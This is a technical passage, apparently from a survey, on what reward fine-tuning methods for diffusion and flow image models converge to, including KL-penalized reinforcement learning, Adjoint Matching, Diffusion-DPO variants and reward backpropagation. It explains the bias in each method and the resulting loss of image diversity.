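One remedy is to train the starting distribution too. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues do this in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024). They first fit a network to V_T, then train a second diffusion model to draw starting noises in proportion to N(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)/β), and finally fine-tune the generator from those noises. With perfect networks and small enough steps, the finished images follow p*.

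A small temperature β makes exp(r/β) numerically unstable as a regression target, so the recommended shortcut is to predict the plain reward from x_T. This shortcut is correct if rewards scatter around the prediction in the same way for every starting noise, but they do not in the table's middle row. There, at β = 0.25, the correct odds of seed 1 over seed 2 are 19 to 1, while the shortcut gives about 1,300 to 1.

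The clearest test used DNA sequences of eight letters, for which the true binding activity is known. Maximizing a learned reward without a penalty gave a learned score of 1.00 and a true score of 0.76. The three-stage method gave 0.99 and 0.88, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave 0.99 and 0.84. The image experiments measured aesthetic reward and KL but had no known target for comparison.

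### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead remove the dependence on the starting noise. During training, the sampler adds fresh noise with variance per unit of time

g_t² = a_t² d(σ_t²/a_t²)/dt.

For flow matching with a_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, this is 2t/(1 − t), which is infinite at pure noise and falls to zero at the finished image. For diffusion models, it corresponds to DDPM, the original stochastic sampler. With this much noise, the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, so x_T and x_0 are independent. V_T is then constant, the bias disappears, and the optimum under the path penalty is p*.

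Other schedules can also erase the starting noise, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one allows any sampler to be used after training. This is because other schedules multiply the guidance by a factor, as noted earlier. If the training noise has c times the memoryless variance, the factor is 2c/(1 + c), which is 1 only at c = 1. At that value, the network learns the score of the noised tilted distribution at every noise level, and a deterministic sampler can follow this score to p* as well as a stochastic one. At any other c, even a perfectly trained network gives the wrong distribution when the sampler changes.

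### Adjoint Matching

The schedule fixes the optimum, and Adjoint Matching is an algorithm for finding it. Each update has three steps:

1. Generate images from the current model with the memoryless sampler, storing the paths but no gradients.
2. Compute A_0 = ∇r(x_0)/β at each finished image and carry it back toward the starting noise, multiplying at each step by the derivative of the base sampler's step.
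3. Fit the velocity network v_θ, with velocities pointing from noise to image, by minimizing

L(θ) = E[Σ_t ‖(2/g_t)(v_θ(x_t, t) − v_base(x_t, t)) − g_t A_t‖²].

At the optimum, the mean of A_t given x_t is ∇V_t/β. The ordinary adjoint method also differentiates through the changes training has made to the model. This adds terms that average to zero at the optimum, so Adjoint Matching drops them, which saves computation and can reduce variance. The optimal control is the loss's only critical point in the space of functions, but a real network's weights may converge to a different solution.

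The main experiment fine-tuned a 512 × 512 flow model on ImageReward, with roughly equal training time for each method. Training did not use HPSv2. Diversity is the average DreamSim feature distance between images. All images below come from the deterministic sampler.

| Method | Reward weight 1/β | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Discrete adjoint | 12,500 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
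| Continuous adjoint | 12,500 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching | 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| DRaFT-1 (no KL penalty) | none | 24.4 | 27.4 |

Adjoint Matching reached DRaFT-1's preference score with more variety. But the three methods with a weight of 12,500 have the same optimum and produced different distributions, so at least two of them had not converged. Adjoint Matching probably had not converged either. Even at a weight of 1,000, scoring 0.01 higher on ImageReward multiplies an image's odds by about 22,000, so the exact target would consist almost entirely of the highest-reward images and would probably be much less varied than the trained model's output.

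### Deterministic control

The memoryless schedule causes practical problems. In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had to clip the noise and use smaller steps near the start of the path because gradients blew up there. On the ImageNet generator SiT-XL/2, they compared the memoryless schedule with two schedules whose noise stays bounded. The schedule with the most noise midway through sampling gave the highest reward and the most varied images, although in theory it is biased.

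Guo and colleagues' own method trains the deterministic sampler by adding a velocity u_t to the base velocity and maximizing the reward minus the integral of f(‖u_t‖), where f is an increasing function such as a square or a fourth power. The penalty for redirecting a seed is now finite, so training can move seed 2 to the better image in the example's last row. The method transports images rather than reweighting them, and Guo and colleagues state that it does not reach the exact tilt.

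Training only the last steps of sampling reduced the time per update on the 4-billion-parameter generator FLUX.2-Klein from 345 to 32 seconds. On SiT-XL/2, stochastic Adjoint Matching over all 50 steps raised ImageReward from −0.66 to −0.08, and training only the last 12 raised it to 0.52. The higher reward does not mean a closer match to p*, because this training leaves the early steps as they were in the base model and so cannot correct how often the generator chooses each layout.

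### Trajectory balance

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to given weights. Their trajectory-balance loss, which outsourced diffusion sampling applies to the starting noise, can also fine-tune the generator:

(log p_θ(τ) − log p(τ) − r(x_0)/β + log Z_φ)².

As before, Z_φ is a learned estimate of Z. If the loss is zero on every path, the path distribution is the full tilt and the images follow p*.

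The initial-value bias also affects trajectory balance, in another form. Both models start from the same Gaussian, so the loss can be zero everywhere only if V_T is constant. If Z_φ depends on x_T, the loss can reach zero in general, but the solution is then p_opt. Trajectory balance therefore needs a memoryless sampler or a learned starting distribution, just as fine-tuning with a KL penalty does.

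### Iterative tilting

Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, reach the target through N small tilts, each with reward weight 1/(Nβ). For a small tilt, the new score is approximately

s_new(x_t) = s_old(x_t) + (a_t/(Nβσ_t²)) Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t).

The covariance is positive in directions where the possible clean images have higher rewards. Each round generates images from the current model, adds noise to them, and trains the next network on a one-sample estimate of this score. The method needs no reward gradients. It also learns the scores of noised images directly, so the starting noise causes no bias.

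Each of the N rounds adds an error of order 1/N², so the total is of order 1/N before network error. For a noisy image with a 5 percent chance of becoming the better image, and β = 0.25, the exact tilt raises that chance to 99.4 percent, a single first-order step to 43 percent, and ten steps to 99.9 percent. More rounds reduce this error but give the networks' errors more chances to accumulate. Pachebat and colleagues tested the method only on a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a linear reward.

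### Search and distillation

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DAV, a method that alternates between search and training. At each noise level, the search step proposes several candidates for the next image, using reward gradients if available, and selects among them by estimated value. The training step makes the selected paths more likely under the model.

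Each search tilts the current model, not the original one. If every round were exact and the sampler memoryless, k rounds would give p(x) exp(k r(x)/β), a tilt at temperature β/k, so the tilt would get stronger with each round. Iterative tilting avoids this by fixing the number of rounds and dividing the reward weight among them. The DAV-KL variant penalizes departures from the original model, which limits the drift but does not give the result a known β.

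On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAV raised the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 8.04, compared with 6.83 for DDPO and 7.22 for DRaFT. ImageReward, which was not the training reward, stayed near its original 0.90 under DAV but fell to 0.27 under DDPO and 0.19 under DRaFT. When the search always started from the original model, the aesthetic score did not rise, so the gain required repeated tilting.

RTDMD (2026) uses reward-tilted distillation to train a generator that needs only a few network calls. If the generator's images have distribution q, maximizing J(q) is the same as minimizing KL(q, p) − E_q[r]/β, an ordinary distillation loss with a reward term added. The gradient of KL(q, p) requires the scores of both distributions, and an auxiliary network can learn the score of q from the generator's samples. This KL penalty applies to images rather than paths, so it has no initial-value bias. However,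 distillation commonly compares the distributions of noised images, and their KL divergence is generally smaller than that of the clean images. Minimizing that loss with the reward added no longer gives exactly p*.

### When the network cannot represent the target

Minimizing KL(q, p*) and minimizing KL(p*, q) give the same answer if the network can represent p*, but can give different answers if it cannot. KL(q, p*), the reverse KL, averages over the model's images and penalizes those that are improbable under the target. KL(p*, q), the forward KL, averages over the target's images and penalizes the model for giving any of them low probability.

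Suppose the target has two equal normal clusters at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and the model can only be a single normal distribution.

| Model | Reverse KL, in nats | Forward KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster: mean 5, variance 1 | 0.7 | 24.3 |
| Both clusters: mean 0, variance 26 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Minimizing the reverse KL favors a model that drops one of the target's clusters, while minimizing the forward KL favors a model that fills the gap between them, where images might be implausible blends. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and reward-tilted distillation both minimize the reverse KL. DAV's training step minimizes the forward KL to the paths its search found, so it cannot restore a cluster that the search missed.

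Fitting a model to good samples can also lose reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with Adjoint Matching, then used score matching to train a second copy on the first model's images. The second model's reward leveled off well below the first's. They argue that score matching measures errors in the network's output, and a small error there can change the reward a lot, as when it deforms a hand.

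### From the optimum to practice

Typical reinforcement learning runs depart from the path-penalty optimum in several other ways. *Reward Score Matching* showed that the usual implementations penalize each step separately and leave later penalties out of the return, so their gradient differs from the gradient of the soft value.

Clipping, which ignores changes in step probability beyond a set limit, does not move the optimum, because the probability ratio is 1 once the model stops changing. But clipping slows training, and a run that ends early can be far from the optimum.

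Reward normalization changes the target. Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation s is equivalent to changing the temperature from β to βs, which strengthens the tilt when s is below 1 and weakens it when s is above 1. With normally distributed rewards and a memoryless sampler, the exact tilt moves the distribution s²/(2β²) nats from the base, while the normalized version moves it 1/(2β²) nats for every prompt. Normalization therefore moves the distribution as far for a prompt whose images have nearly equal rewards as for one whose images have very different rewards.

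The nominal KL weight can also overstate the penalty. If the code averages the squared difference between step means over the d values in an image instead of summing it, the true penalty is smaller by a factor of d, which is 65,536 for Stable Diffusion 3 at 512 × 512 pixels. Some training runs use a KL weight of zero, and then only the initial parameters, the learning rate and the stopping time keep the model near the base.

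## What does preference optimization on image pairs converge to?

Preference optimization trains the generator directly on a fixed set of human choices between two images. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't need a reward model or new images generated throughout training, but in theory it reaches the same p*.

Most experiments use Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of such choices. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts after dropping the 12 percent that were ties. That is about 14 pairs per prompt.

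### From choices to a reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard basis for reward models, people choose image A over image B with probability

P(A over B) = S(r(A) − r(B)),

where S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. In the three-image example, people would choose B over A 73 percent of the time, C over B 73 percent, and C over A 88 percent. Under this model the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so majority preferences cannot run in a circle. The choices determine each reward up to a constant for the prompt, which the tilt ignores anyway.

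### Direct preference optimization

The usual procedure fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the generator on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages for language models. They started from the same expression for the reward as the proof that p* maximizes J:

r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z.

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels:

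P(A over B) = S(β log(p*(A)/p(A)) − β log(p*(B)/p(B))).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the trainable model p_θ in place of p* and fits this probability to the recorded choices. With x⁺ for the preferred image and x⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[log S(β log(p_θ(x⁺)/p(x⁺)) − β log(p_θ(x⁻)/p(x⁻)))].

The quantity inside S is the margin. Each update raises the log-probability of x⁺ and lowers that of x⁻, and the update is larger when the model's implied reward is higher for x⁻ than for x⁺.

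A 73 percent preference for B over A corresponds to a margin of 1, so the log-ratios of the two images must differ by 1 at β = 1 and by 4 at β = 0.25. The same votes can therefore produce either tilted column of the earlier table, depending on the β in the loss.

The optimum is exactly p* if the choices follow Bradley–Terry, the model's likelihoods are exact, and the model can represent p*. The comparisons must also link every image the base can produce to every other, either directly or through a chain of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form can represent any Bradley–Terry reward, up to the constant.

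The argument also assumes enough votes to estimate the choice probabilities. If each pair has only one vote and the model can fit every pair separately, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow and never reaches a minimum. The probability of each rejected image relative to the preferred one then approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A real network shares its weights across pairs, so conflicting votes on similar images limit the margins, but the result still depends on when training stops.

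### How Diffusion-DPO approximates the loss

A diffusion model does not provide the likelihood of a finished image. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, works around this with three approximations that Li and colleagues describe.

The method penalizes the KL divergence between distributions over whole denoising paths rather than final images, and it uses path probabilities in the log-ratios. By itself, this substitution is harmless with the memoryless schedule, but under other schedules it reintroduces the initial-value bias.

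The loss averages over the denoising paths by which the current model could have produced a given image. These paths are hard to sample, so Diffusion-DPO instead uses paths made by adding noise to the image. With a perfect base model, small steps and the memoryless schedule, this substitution is exact when the current model is the base or p*, because reweighting finished images does not change how noise is added to each one. It is usually inexact for models between the base and p*, and it is inexact for an imperfect network.

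**Training moves the average over steps outside the loss.** A path's log-ratio is a sum over T steps, so computing the loss exactly requires every step for every pair. Training instead picks one step at random and multiplies its term by T. Because −log S is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the average of the resulting losses an upper bound on the original loss, and the two are equal only if every step contributes equally to the margin. At high noise, the noisy versions of two images look almost alike, so those steps are unlikely to contribute as much as the others. Minimizing the bound therefore does not generally give p*, even with unlimited data.

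What remains is a comparison of denoising errors. Let D(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_base(x_t)‖², where ε is the noise added to x and the other two terms are the noise predictions of the trained and base networks. The practical loss is

−E[log S(−B (D(x⁺) − D(x⁻)))],

where B is the number that papers report as β.

### Why the reported β is not a temperature

The derivation gives B = βT c_t, with

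c_t = ½ (SNR_s/SNR_t − 1), SNR_t = a_t²/σ_t²,

where s is the next lower noise level. In practice B is a constant that absorbs both T and c_t. Li and colleagues set it to 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6,000 for SDXL and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in their own variant.

No single temperature describes a loss with a constant B, because the corresponding β changes with the noise level. For the 1,000-step schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.5, c_t is about 0.5 near the clean image and 0.003 in the middle, so a B of 2,000 corresponds to a β of about 4 near the clean image and 600 in the middle. If the code averages the squared error over the 16,384 latent values instead of summing it, these β values become 0.0002 and 0.04.

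Experiments do not show B behaving like a temperature either. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageReward scores of 0.61, 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64 for its variant, APO, at B values of 300, 500, 1,000 and 1,500, so the smallest value gave the lowest score. This may be partly because ImageReward is not the reward implied by the votes. The learning rate was also inversely proportional to B, so changing B changed how far the weights moved in a fixed number of steps.

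*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the temperature after training. They multiply the difference between the tuned and base scores by w, add the result to the base score, and argue that this samples at temperature β/w. This is correct for clean images if the tuned model has reached p*, but for noisy images the method has the same flaw as classifier-free guidance.

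In the earlier example, two equally probable noisy images had a 95 percent and a 5 percent chance of the better outcome. The exact noised target at β = 0.25 favors the first image by about 19 to 1, while starting from β = 1 and using w = 4 favors it by more than 800 to 1. Jin and colleagues found a close match in one dimension, but they used a much gentler, linear reward.

### Images that nobody compared

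*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of language models, shows that DPO does not update the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Suppose the pairs in the three-image example include only A and B. At β = 1, the DPO loss determines the odds between A and B but does not constrain the probability of C. A model that returns C 90 percent of the time, and splits the rest between A and B in the right ratio, has the same loss as p*. Its KL divergence from the base is 2.4 nats, which the KL objective would penalize but the DPO loss does not.

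Training a neural network on image pairs also changes how likely it is to produce images that were never compared, because every update changes shared weights. Wang and colleagues showed this with a small diffusion model trained on points from a circle in 32 dimensions. Each pair had one point from each half of the circle, and the point from the right half was always preferred. Diffusion-DPO moved samples toward the right half, but many of them left the circle. The exact tilt could not put many samples off the circle, because the base model produces almost none there.

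In real image datasets, the pairs may come from a different distribution than the base model's. Pick-a-Pic v2, for example, contains images made by SDXL-beta and Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 is trained on these pairs, many images typical of that model have no close counterpart in the data.

Generating new pairs from the current model improves coverage but can change the target. The Diffusion-DPO baseline in *PrefPI* (2026) uses the previous round's model as the new reference, so the tilt can get stronger with each round, as it does in DAV. *SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024) reports that repeated rounds of this kind of online training led to artificially high rewards and very similar images.

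### Disagreement among annotators

Different people may have different rewards, and their pooled choices need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) simulated minority opinions by reversing 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels at random. Diffusion-DPO performed worse as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 30 percent, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a negative ImageReward score after training.

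If some preference labels were reversed at random, exact DPO would produce a weaker tilt. When 30 percent of the labels flip, an 88 percent preference becomes 65 percent, and the reward difference shrinks from 2 to 0.63. The model should therefore stay closer to the base model, not score below it. A negative score does not prove that training damaged the model, since the untuned model also scored slightly below zero in two other papers' tests.

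### Preferred images can become less likely

The margin depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If the preferred image becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the margin grows by β log 5 and the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data in language models.

Lowering the likelihood of a preferred image can be correct. For example, people prefer image B to image A, but at β = 0.25 the exact target lowers B's probability from 0.25 to 0.08 because image C is even better. The drop is worrying when probability moves from the compared images to others that aren't known to be good.

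In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked Diffusion-DPO training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that denoising errors rose on both preferred and rejected images while the margin between them kept growing. PickScore and HPSv2 scores improved early, then leveled off or fell, and long training produced oversaturated colors and texture artifacts.

### Attempts at repair

Fu and colleagues shrink the rejected image's gradient whenever it would raise the error on the preferred image. With g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's output, they multiply the rejected image's gradient by

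λ = (1 − μ) ‖g⁺‖² / (g⁺·g⁻),

clipped between 0 and 1, and leave it unchanged if the two gradients do not point in similar directions. To first order, and up to an approximation that the slack μ must absorb, no step then increases the preferred image's error. The change also moves the point at which training settles, so the link to p* is lost. With the μ of 0.9 used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the update is often close to supervised fine-tuning on preferred images.

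Li and colleagues show that an idealized Diffusion-DPO, before the step-by-step bound, minimizes a forward KL divergence. Their method, DMPO, keeps the log-ratios but minimizes the reverse KL divergence. Its loss is lowest at a finite margin of log((1 − α)/α), or 4.6 at α = 0.01, so a single vote no longer pushes the margin to infinity. But this margin is the same for every pair, however strong the preference. In a two-dimensional test where the preferred data had two clusters in a 6:4 ratio, DMPO concentrated on the larger one. Li and colleagues present this as more precise alignment, but a sampler of the tilted distribution should keep both clusters.

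APO, from Wang and colleagues, penalizes errors more in directions where the base network's prediction changes quickly, since those directions tend to lead away from natural images. The weighted errors no longer correspond to the log-probabilities of the sampler's steps, so the derivation from p* doesn't apply to APO either.

All three papers report ImageReward on the HPSv2 prompts:

| Source and generator | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO | Proposed method |
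|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SD 1.5 | −0.12 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Fu and colleagues, SD 1.5 | −0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Wang and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Li and colleagues, SDXL | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Fu and colleagues, SDXL | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images beats Diffusion-DPO by a wide margin, probably because stronger generators made many of those images, so copying them helps regardless of the votes. Supervised fine-tuning converges to the distribution of preferred images in the dataset, which is not a tilt of the base distribution. On SDXL, it loses its advantage over Diffusion-DPO, and the repairs add little to Diffusion-DPO.

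*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) addresses the noising approximation, arguing that the training target always points back to one finished image, whatever the model would do at that step. Its method, DDSPO, instead uses another network's predictions as targets. In one version, the base model's prediction for the full prompt is the preferred target, and its prediction for a damaged prompt is the rejected one. With both methods trained on the same synthetic pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score rose from 0.42 to 0.48 with Diffusion-DPO and to 0.50 with DDSPO.

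### What human raters preferred

Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and their raters preferred the tuned SDXL to the original. Later studies mostly test the newer methods. In a blind study of *ToPO* (2026), another successor, 16 participants preferred its images overall to those of the original SDXL in 66.0 percent of comparisons and to those of Diffusion-DPO in 63.3 percent. The rates are close, so these participants probably saw little difference between Diffusion-DPO and the base, although the study was small and allowed ties. Wang and colleagues had 40 participants each rate 50 sets of SDXL images from the base, Diffusion-DPO and APO. The participants favored APO for realism in 78 percent of comparisons and for aesthetics in 76 percent.

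### Diversity after DPO

The few available measurements suggest that Diffusion-DPO reduces diversity among images generated for the same prompt, although *Inversion-DPO* (2025) describes it as avoiding mode collapse. Wang and colleagues tracked the LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt and the variance of DINO features. Both were lower under Diffusion-DPO than under APO throughout training, and the gap widened. They plot these curves without printing the values, so there is no exact figure for how much diversity Diffusion-DPO removes from its base model.

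Fréchet distance to real photographs gives less direct evidence, because it depends on both variety and realism. It rose during Diffusion-DPO training on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, while APO lowered it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 20 to 16.65. In the DDSPO experiments, it rose from 13.05 to 18.02 after Diffusion-DPO and to 16.39 after DDSPO. Some of that increase came from a mismatch between the training prompts and the test captions. The Inception Score, which rewards recognizable and varied images across prompts, barely changed under Diffusion-DPO, from 36.76 to 36.64.

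Even exact DPO would preserve any lack of variety in the base among images with equal rewards. Shekhar and colleagues therefore add a bonus for entropy to the objective. With weight γ on the bonus, the optimum becomes proportional to

p(x)^(β/(β+γ)) exp(r(x)/(β+γ)).

The exponent on p flattens the base distribution, and the larger denominator weakens the tilt. At γ = β, a ratio of nine red cars to every blue one in the base would fall to three to one. The reported gain in image variety comes from this different target, not from a closer match to p*.

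Variety is a property of a set of images, so a vote between two single images also cannot capture a preference for it. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares groups of images instead, which reduced gender and racial bias in the people a text-to-image model depicted.

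## What does reward backpropagation converge to without a KL penalty?

Most preference models are neural networks, so they supply a gradient as well as a score, and a deterministic sampler is differentiable too. Reward backpropagation uses both. It generates an image, computes how the score would change with each of the generator's weights, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the score. The objective is

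J_0(θ) = E[r(x_0(θ, x_T))],

where x_T is Gaussian starting noise and x_0 is the finished image. Unlike J, it has no KL term.

### Differentiating through the sampler

A change to the weights at an early step affects the finished image through every later step. If a step of size h subtracts h·v(x_t) from the noisy image x_t, it multiplies any small change in x_t by the matrix I − h ∂v/∂x_t. Computing the exact gradient therefore requires the internal activations of every step, and the product of many such matrices can become very large.

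*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) made the computation practical with DRaFT. DRaFT trains only small low-rank matrices added to the frozen weights (LoRA), and recomputes most activations instead of storing them. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV uses only the last step and averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the finished image.

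Two other methods from 2023 shorten the chain differently. ReFL stops at a random late step and scores the predicted clean image. AlignProp computes gradients through randomly chosen steps.

Training also works better when gradients pass through fewer sampling steps. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 steps. The HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.303 when they backpropagated through all 50 sampling steps, to 0.343 with the last ten, and to 0.347 with only the last one. Gradients exploded in the longer chains, and clipping the gradients made up only part of the difference. On aesthetic scores, the fastest variant learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which uses no reward gradients.

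### The optimum does not depend on the base

Maximizing expected reward alone puts all probability on the highest-reward images, regardless of the base distribution p. In the three-image example, the optimal generator always returns image C, whatever C's probability under p.

If several images tie for the highest reward, any split of probability among them is optimal. The objective then allows variety but does not favor it. Exact ties are rare with learned rewards, so the optimum is usually a single image per prompt.

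Clark and colleagues attribute collapse to deficiencies in the reward models. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove the result above and conclude that collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, whatever the reward. This explains the loss of variety, but a flawed reward can still explain why the highest-reward image is ugly.

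Training usually stops long before this optimum, so the intermediate distributions matter as much as the optimum itself. Two idealized versions of training produce very different intermediate distributions.

### If training reweights images

Suppose training can adjust the probability of each image separately, and does so by natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by the change in the distribution instead of the change in the weights. Then

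d log q_τ(x)/dτ = r(x) − E_{q_τ}[r],

where τ is training time and q_0 = p. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) identifies this as the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. Subtracting the equation for image B from the one for image A removes the average, so their log-odds change at the constant rate r(A) − r(B). Integrating gives

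q_τ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(τ r(x)).

This is the reward-tilted distribution with β = 1/τ. In the three-image example, stopping at τ = 1 gives the β = 1 column, and stopping at τ = 4 gives the β = 0.25 column. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives the same solution for pass-or-fail rewards.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the model is also an exact tilt at every moment of this flow. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives its temperature at time t as β/(1 − exp(−βt)), which settles at β. At β = 0.25 and t = 4, the penalized model's temperature is 0.40, while the unpenalized model's has reached 0.25 and will keep falling. Choosing β therefore sets the tilt where the penalized flow settles, whereas only the stopping time determines the tilt without a penalty.

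The result depends on using the natural gradient. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the ordinary gradient for a model with one adjustable logit per outcome. They find

d log(q(A)/q(B))/dτ = q(A) a(A) − q(B) a(B),

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's update is now proportional to how often the model already produces it, so common outcomes gain an advantage unrelated to their reward.

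The three-image example shows that stopping the ordinary gradient early does not give a tilt. At the start, image C has the highest reward but a probability of only 0.05, so its logit rises at a rate of 0.08, compared with 0.16 for image B. By the time the average reward reaches 0.81, the same as in the tilt at β = 1, B has 62 percent of the probability and C just under 10 percent, whereas the exact tilt gives them 39 and 21 percent. The KL divergence from the base is 0.37 nats, compared with 0.25 for the tilt.

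The two flows also differ when outcomes tie for the highest reward. If the red and blue cars of the earlier example tie, the natural gradient keeps their nine-to-one ratio. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio of red to blue keeps growing as long as the model still produces any worse images. Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. The resulting distribution is proportional to the reward itself and does not depend on the base. In the example, it would be one-third B and two-thirds C.

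### If training moves images

Backpropagation uses the slope of the reward at an image, and so it suggests a different idealization. Each starting noise keeps its own image, and training pushes that image uphill:

dx/dτ = ∇r(x).

Consider a base with two equal clusters at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. The reward has a peak of height 1 at −5 and one of height 2 at 5, and falls by half the squared distance from the peak on each side. After τ = 4, the two flows give:

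| | Share in better cluster | Standard deviation within a cluster | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 98% | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Moving uphill | 50% | 0.02 | 1.5 |

Moving uphill removes almost all variation within each cluster but leaves half the images at the lower peak, however long training lasts. The starting positions determine the balance between clusters, regardless of the peaks' heights. The average reward can never exceed 1.5, although the best possible value is 2.

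Images that move uphill can also leave the region where the base has any probability. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives the example of handwritten digits with a reward for brightness. The gradient of this reward is the same at every pixel, so following it turns the black background gray instead of making the digits brighter. (A squared-distance penalty on the movement gives the flow a defined endpoint, the transport target described earlier, but does not prevent this.)

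Transport can reach the tilted distribution if the velocity includes two more terms:

dx/dτ = ∇r(x)/β + ∇log p(x) − ∇log q_τ(x).

The second term moves images toward those that are more probable under the base model, and the third spreads them out where the current model generates too many. Together, the terms give steepest descent on KL(q, p*) in Wasserstein geometry, which measures distance by how far probability has to move. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) trains one-step generators with flows of this kind. Plain reward backpropagation omits the second and third terms.

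### What changes in a real network

A network cannot move each image independently. Let M(z) be the matrix of derivatives of the finished image x(z) with respect to the weights, for starting noise z. A small gradient step on the average reward moves the image from z by an amount proportional to

E_z'[M(z) M(z')ᵀ ∇r(x(z'))].

Because all images are generated with the same network weights, the image generated from noise z is moved by the reward gradients of images generated from other noises z', as well as by its own. If each image simply moved uphill on the reward, only z' = z would matter. Training can therefore push many images in a common direction, such as toward the same lighting, and can move an image from one cluster to another. Nothing makes these moves match the probabilities that a reward-tilted distribution would give each cluster.

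Truncation limits M(z')ᵀ to the last K steps, but M(z) still covers every step because the sampler uses the new weights throughout. Training through only the last step should therefore also change the early steps, as Clark and colleagues observed. When they switched from the original model to one tuned with DRaFT-1 partway through sampling, the images changed substantially only if the tuned weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. The truncated update is also no longer the gradient of the average reward, so training may settle somewhere other than that reward's maximum.

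Low-rank adapters limit how the weights can change, but they don't prevent collapse. Jena and colleagues saw a severe loss of variety even when using them. After training, multiplying the adapters by a number α below 1 is a convenient way to move the model back toward its base.

In the ideal reweighting flow, adapter scaling and early stopping would be equivalent. Training to time τ adds τ r(x) to each image's logit. Scaling that change by α gives the exact tilt at β = 1/(ατ), as does stopping at time ατ. This equivalence fails in a network, where images depend on the weights in a more complicated way. Jena and colleagues show that if the loss is approximately quadratic between the original and trained weights, scaling approximately minimizes the training loss plus a penalty on the distance the weights have moved. That distance is not a KL divergence between image distributions, so α does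 not correspond to a known β either.

### Collapse in practice

Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on an aesthetic score, using 45 animal names as prompts. The images improved at first and then became nearly identical. Dropout in the reward model, which randomly disables parts of the network each time it scores an image, did not prevent this even at a rate of 0.95. Jena and colleagues explain that dropout fails because the reward, averaged over the random choices, is another fixed reward function with an equally narrow optimum.

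Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding dissimilarity between images in the same training batch. A large weight on this term increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylized.

They then compared three ways to limit overfitting: adapter scaling, early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained on HPSv2 and tested how well the gains carried over to PickScore. Adapter scaling did best and needs only one training run, while each KL weight needs its own. For a model trained on a mix of rewards, they scaled the adapters by 0.75.

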